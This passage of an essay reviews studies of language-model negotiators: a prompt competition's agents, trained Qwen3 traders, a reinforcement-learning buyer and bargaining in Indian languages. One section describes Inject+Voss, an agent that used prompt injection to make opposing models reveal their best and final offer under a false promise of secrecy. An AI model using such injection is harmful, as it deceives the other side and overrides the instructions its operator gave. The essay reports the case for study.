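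The paper's regressions show no significant link between dominance and agreement in any of the four tasks, although it also describes dominance as raising the risk of impasse. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often. This is only weak evidence that dominance causes impasse, because negotiations that are going badly also tend to run longer.

Warmth was not assigned at random, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways too. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1 per cent or less of the variation in prices and points between negotiations, so most of the difference between good and bad prompts must have come from something else. Participants who entered both rounds seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from the first, as they generally made their prompts colder and more dominant for the final.

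MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release for the paper's publication in PNAS, describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get everything it could out of the deal, and it did well at both.

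### Tactics for use against machines

The overall winner, NegoMate, made the model reason step by step before negotiating. It seems to be the agent that Vaccaro and colleagues describe as earning the most points in the contract negotiations. Its prompt told the model to analyze its role, the importance of each issue, the acceptable price range, the other side's likely priorities and the possible strategies, and to hide this reasoning from the other side. This advice is standard in negotiation textbooks, but people seldom have the time or patience to follow it before each of several hundred negotiations.

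An agent called Inject+Voss relied on prompt injection, or text in a message that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction from its operator. According to MIT Sloan, it asked the other agent to list its opening offer, a middle offer and its best and final offer, and assured it that the answer would stay hidden. If the other agent later proposed something worse than its best offer, Inject+Voss replied with a question that the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends, "How am I supposed to do that?" Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left, which hurt its overall result.

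The IRP coding would probably miss this tactic. A request for a list of offers looks like a neutral request for information, and a puzzled question is neither a threat nor an appeal to rules. The victim would look like a model that gives away its limits, even though its opponent's prompt caused it to do so.

### Five models with the same advice

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* used the opposite design, with one set of advice and five models. They bargained over consumer goods for up to ten rounds, each against every model, including itself, in both roles. Buyers had a secret limit and sellers a secret cost. These are the results for the 400 products on which a deal was possible:

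| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the gain, per deal | 47% | 45% | 34% | 35% | 24% |
| Deals reached as buyer | 98% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Seller's share of the gain, per deal | 77% | 73% | 58% | 50% | 58% |
| Deals reached as seller | 96% | 92% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than the others, giving up an average of 55 per cent of the remaining gap between its price and its cost in each round. With a cost of $100, for example, it might open at $304 and drop to $192 in the next round. The models differed less as buyers, with opening offers 34 to 40 per cent below the asking price.

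Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, giving up 67 per cent of its remaining room to concede per round, against 47 per cent for o3. It also had the shortest negotiations, at 5.7 rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's lasted 7.1. Yet Flash got the smallest share and the fewest deals. As a seller, it closed about as many deals as any other model. The finding that warm agents reach more deals can still hold, because a negotiator can be friendly in its wording and firm on price.

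The shared prompt advised the models to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so o3's high openings may partly reflect how literally it follows the prompt. Results also depended on the opponent. When no profitable deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below cost 11.5 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5 per cent of the time. Their averages across all five buyers were 2.3 and 1.9 per cent, exactly a fifth of those figures, which implies that neither sold below cost to any other buyer.

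### What training added and removed

The same researchers trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates many times and behaviour that earned higher rewards becomes more likely. GPT-4.1 was the only opponent during reinforcement learning and was also the opponent for the results below.

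| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the gain, per deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Possible deals reached by the 14B seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Sales below cost by the 8B seller when no good deal was possible | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training made the models tougher negotiators, and reinforcement learning reversed this. The pattern was similar against o3-mini, which the models hadn't met in training. Depending on its training, Qwen3-14B could close nearly every possible deal as a seller, or half of them. These changes are much larger than those Li and colleagues got by training models on human Diplomacy messages.

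The reward was the model's share of the gain if it reached a deal and zero if it didn't, plus up to 1.5 points for correct formatting and consistent offers. A sale below cost also earned zero for profit, the same as walking away. The researchers argue that this pushed the models towards closing deals, since only a deal could earn anything for profit.

The 14B seller's results fit this. After imitation, its share per deal was at most about 68 per cent, but half its negotiations failed, so it got no more than 34 per cent of the possible gain overall. After reinforcement learning, its softer style got it about 40 per cent (a deal rate of 0.990 × a share per deal of 0.402).

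It doesn't fit the 8B buyer, which after imitation closed 69.8 per cent of possible deals and so got about 28 per cent of the gain overall. After reinforcement learning, it would have got at most 20.4 per cent even if it had closed every deal. A reward for profit shouldn't have produced that drop. The points for formatting may have dominated the training, or the training may have worked badly on this model.

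### Training a buyer on profit

A similar reward pushed another model in the other direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer of products from Amazon. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software blocked it from selling below cost, which kept the buyer from profiting from the seller's mistakes.

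For a completed deal, the reward was

R = (B − P) ÷ |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price, and the researchers limited R to between −1 and 1. Buying at the seller's cost earned 1, and paying the whole budget earned 0. An impasse also earned 0. Offering more than the budget, or breaking the format, ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. Unlike the Qwen3 models in the other study, this buyer therefore had a clear reason to prefer walking away to making a loss.

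Liu and colleagues describe four phases. The untrained buyer bargained naively and opened close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower, and its rewards rose. Between rounds 12 and 20, its openings were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to make concessions and argue for its price, and its results improved again until about round 60. After training, the buyer got more of the gain than leading models over ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers that it hadn't met in training and against sellers with hostile personas.

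The buyer's share of the gain fell during the deadlock phase. The researchers attribute this to deadlocks, but they calculated the share only from completed deals, so failed negotiations can't have lowered it directly. The few sellers who still agreed may have been the ones who held out for a good price.

An invented example shows why such a reward can favour low opening offers even when they make more negotiations fail. Suppose the buyer's budget is $100 and the seller's cost is $60. A mild buyer opens at $80 and always settles at $84. A hard buyer opens at $62 and settles at $68, but 40 per cent of its negotiations fail.

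| | Mild opening | Hard opening |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 60% |
| Reward per deal | 16 ÷ 40 = 0.40 | 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80 |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Buyer's average profit | $16.00 | $19.20 |
| Seller's average profit | $24.00 | $4.80 |
| Average reward if each failure costs 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Training on this reward would favour the hard buyer, although its failures to agree lose 40 per cent of the joint gain. The preference reverses if the hard buyer's agreement rate drops below 50 per cent, which is one reason a model might back away from extreme opening offers after a period of deadlock. It also reverses if the reward subtracts more than 0.2 for every failure. But such a penalty would also punish the buyer for leaving when no good deal exists, so the training would have to distinguish those cases from failures to reach a good deal.

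Both studies used the same learning algorithm and rewarded the model with a share of the gain, or nothing if the talks ended without a deal. The model that had just learned to hold out lost its toughness, while the one that had made opening offers near its limit became tougher. The two models also had different opponents and penalties. Knowing that a developer rewarded profit isn't enough to predict how the resulting model will negotiate.

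### Bargaining in another language

Changing the language a model negotiates in should matter less than changing its objective. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in 4,320 games between GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models played in English, Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, and no model played against itself. In one type of game, a player proposed how to divide 100 units, and both players got nothing if the other refused. The other types were a sale and an exchange of resources.

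| | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division: average first offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Division: acceptance rate | 93.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| Sale: agreement rate | 97.1% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Exchange: resources traded | 16.1 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

In the division game, the models made significantly lower offers in Punjabi than in English, and accepted offers significantly less often in both Punjabi and Gujarati. Lower offers could explain the refusals in Punjabi but not in Gujarati, where first offers were the same as in English. The models traded more in all three Indian languages, though their payoffs hardly changed. Language had no significant effect on how buyers and sellers divided the gain from a sale.

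Sinha and colleagues repeated the division game with two paraphrases of the language instruction and a version written in the target language. The main differences remained, but one result varied with the wording. In Punjabi, the proposer came out ahead in 70.8 per cent of games with one paraphrase and in 52 to 57 per cent with the other versions. Rewording can have a much larger effect, as Ye and colleagues found with GPT-5.2's persona.

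The differences between languages may be partly due to the instruction to speak and bargain only in the chosen language and to "negotiate accordingly". This wording could have prompted the models to imitate how the language's speakers supposedly haggle. The English games had no such instruction, so running them with the same wording would separate the effect of the language from that of the instruction. The published averages also combine all four models, so they don't show how much any one of them changed.

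### What to hold fixed before crediting a model

To compare named models fairly, researchers have to specify the exact version of each, including any extra training, and give them all the same complete prompt in the same language. The prompt includes any personality profile or instruction to make concessions, like those in the jersey disputes. The models also need the same opponents, roles, private limits, number of rounds and consequences for failing to agree. If another model labels the moves, researchers should use the same one throughout and check its accuracy separately on each negotiating model's messages.

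Even then, a single prompt can mislead. Here are invented agreement rates for two models facing the same opponents:

| | Cold prompt | Plain prompt | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Model B | 65% | 70% | 75% |

The models look identical with the plain prompt, but B seems more agreeable with the cold prompt and A with the warm one. Neither is consistently more agreeable across all three prompts. A clearly responds more to its instructions, though, and it would be fair to attribute that difference to the models.

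The competition's 197 final prompts would suit a real version of this test, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reusing them with other technical settings. Researchers could run every prompt on several current models, always against the same fixed set of opponents. If one model reached more deals than another with nearly every prompt, the wording would be unlikely to explain the difference.
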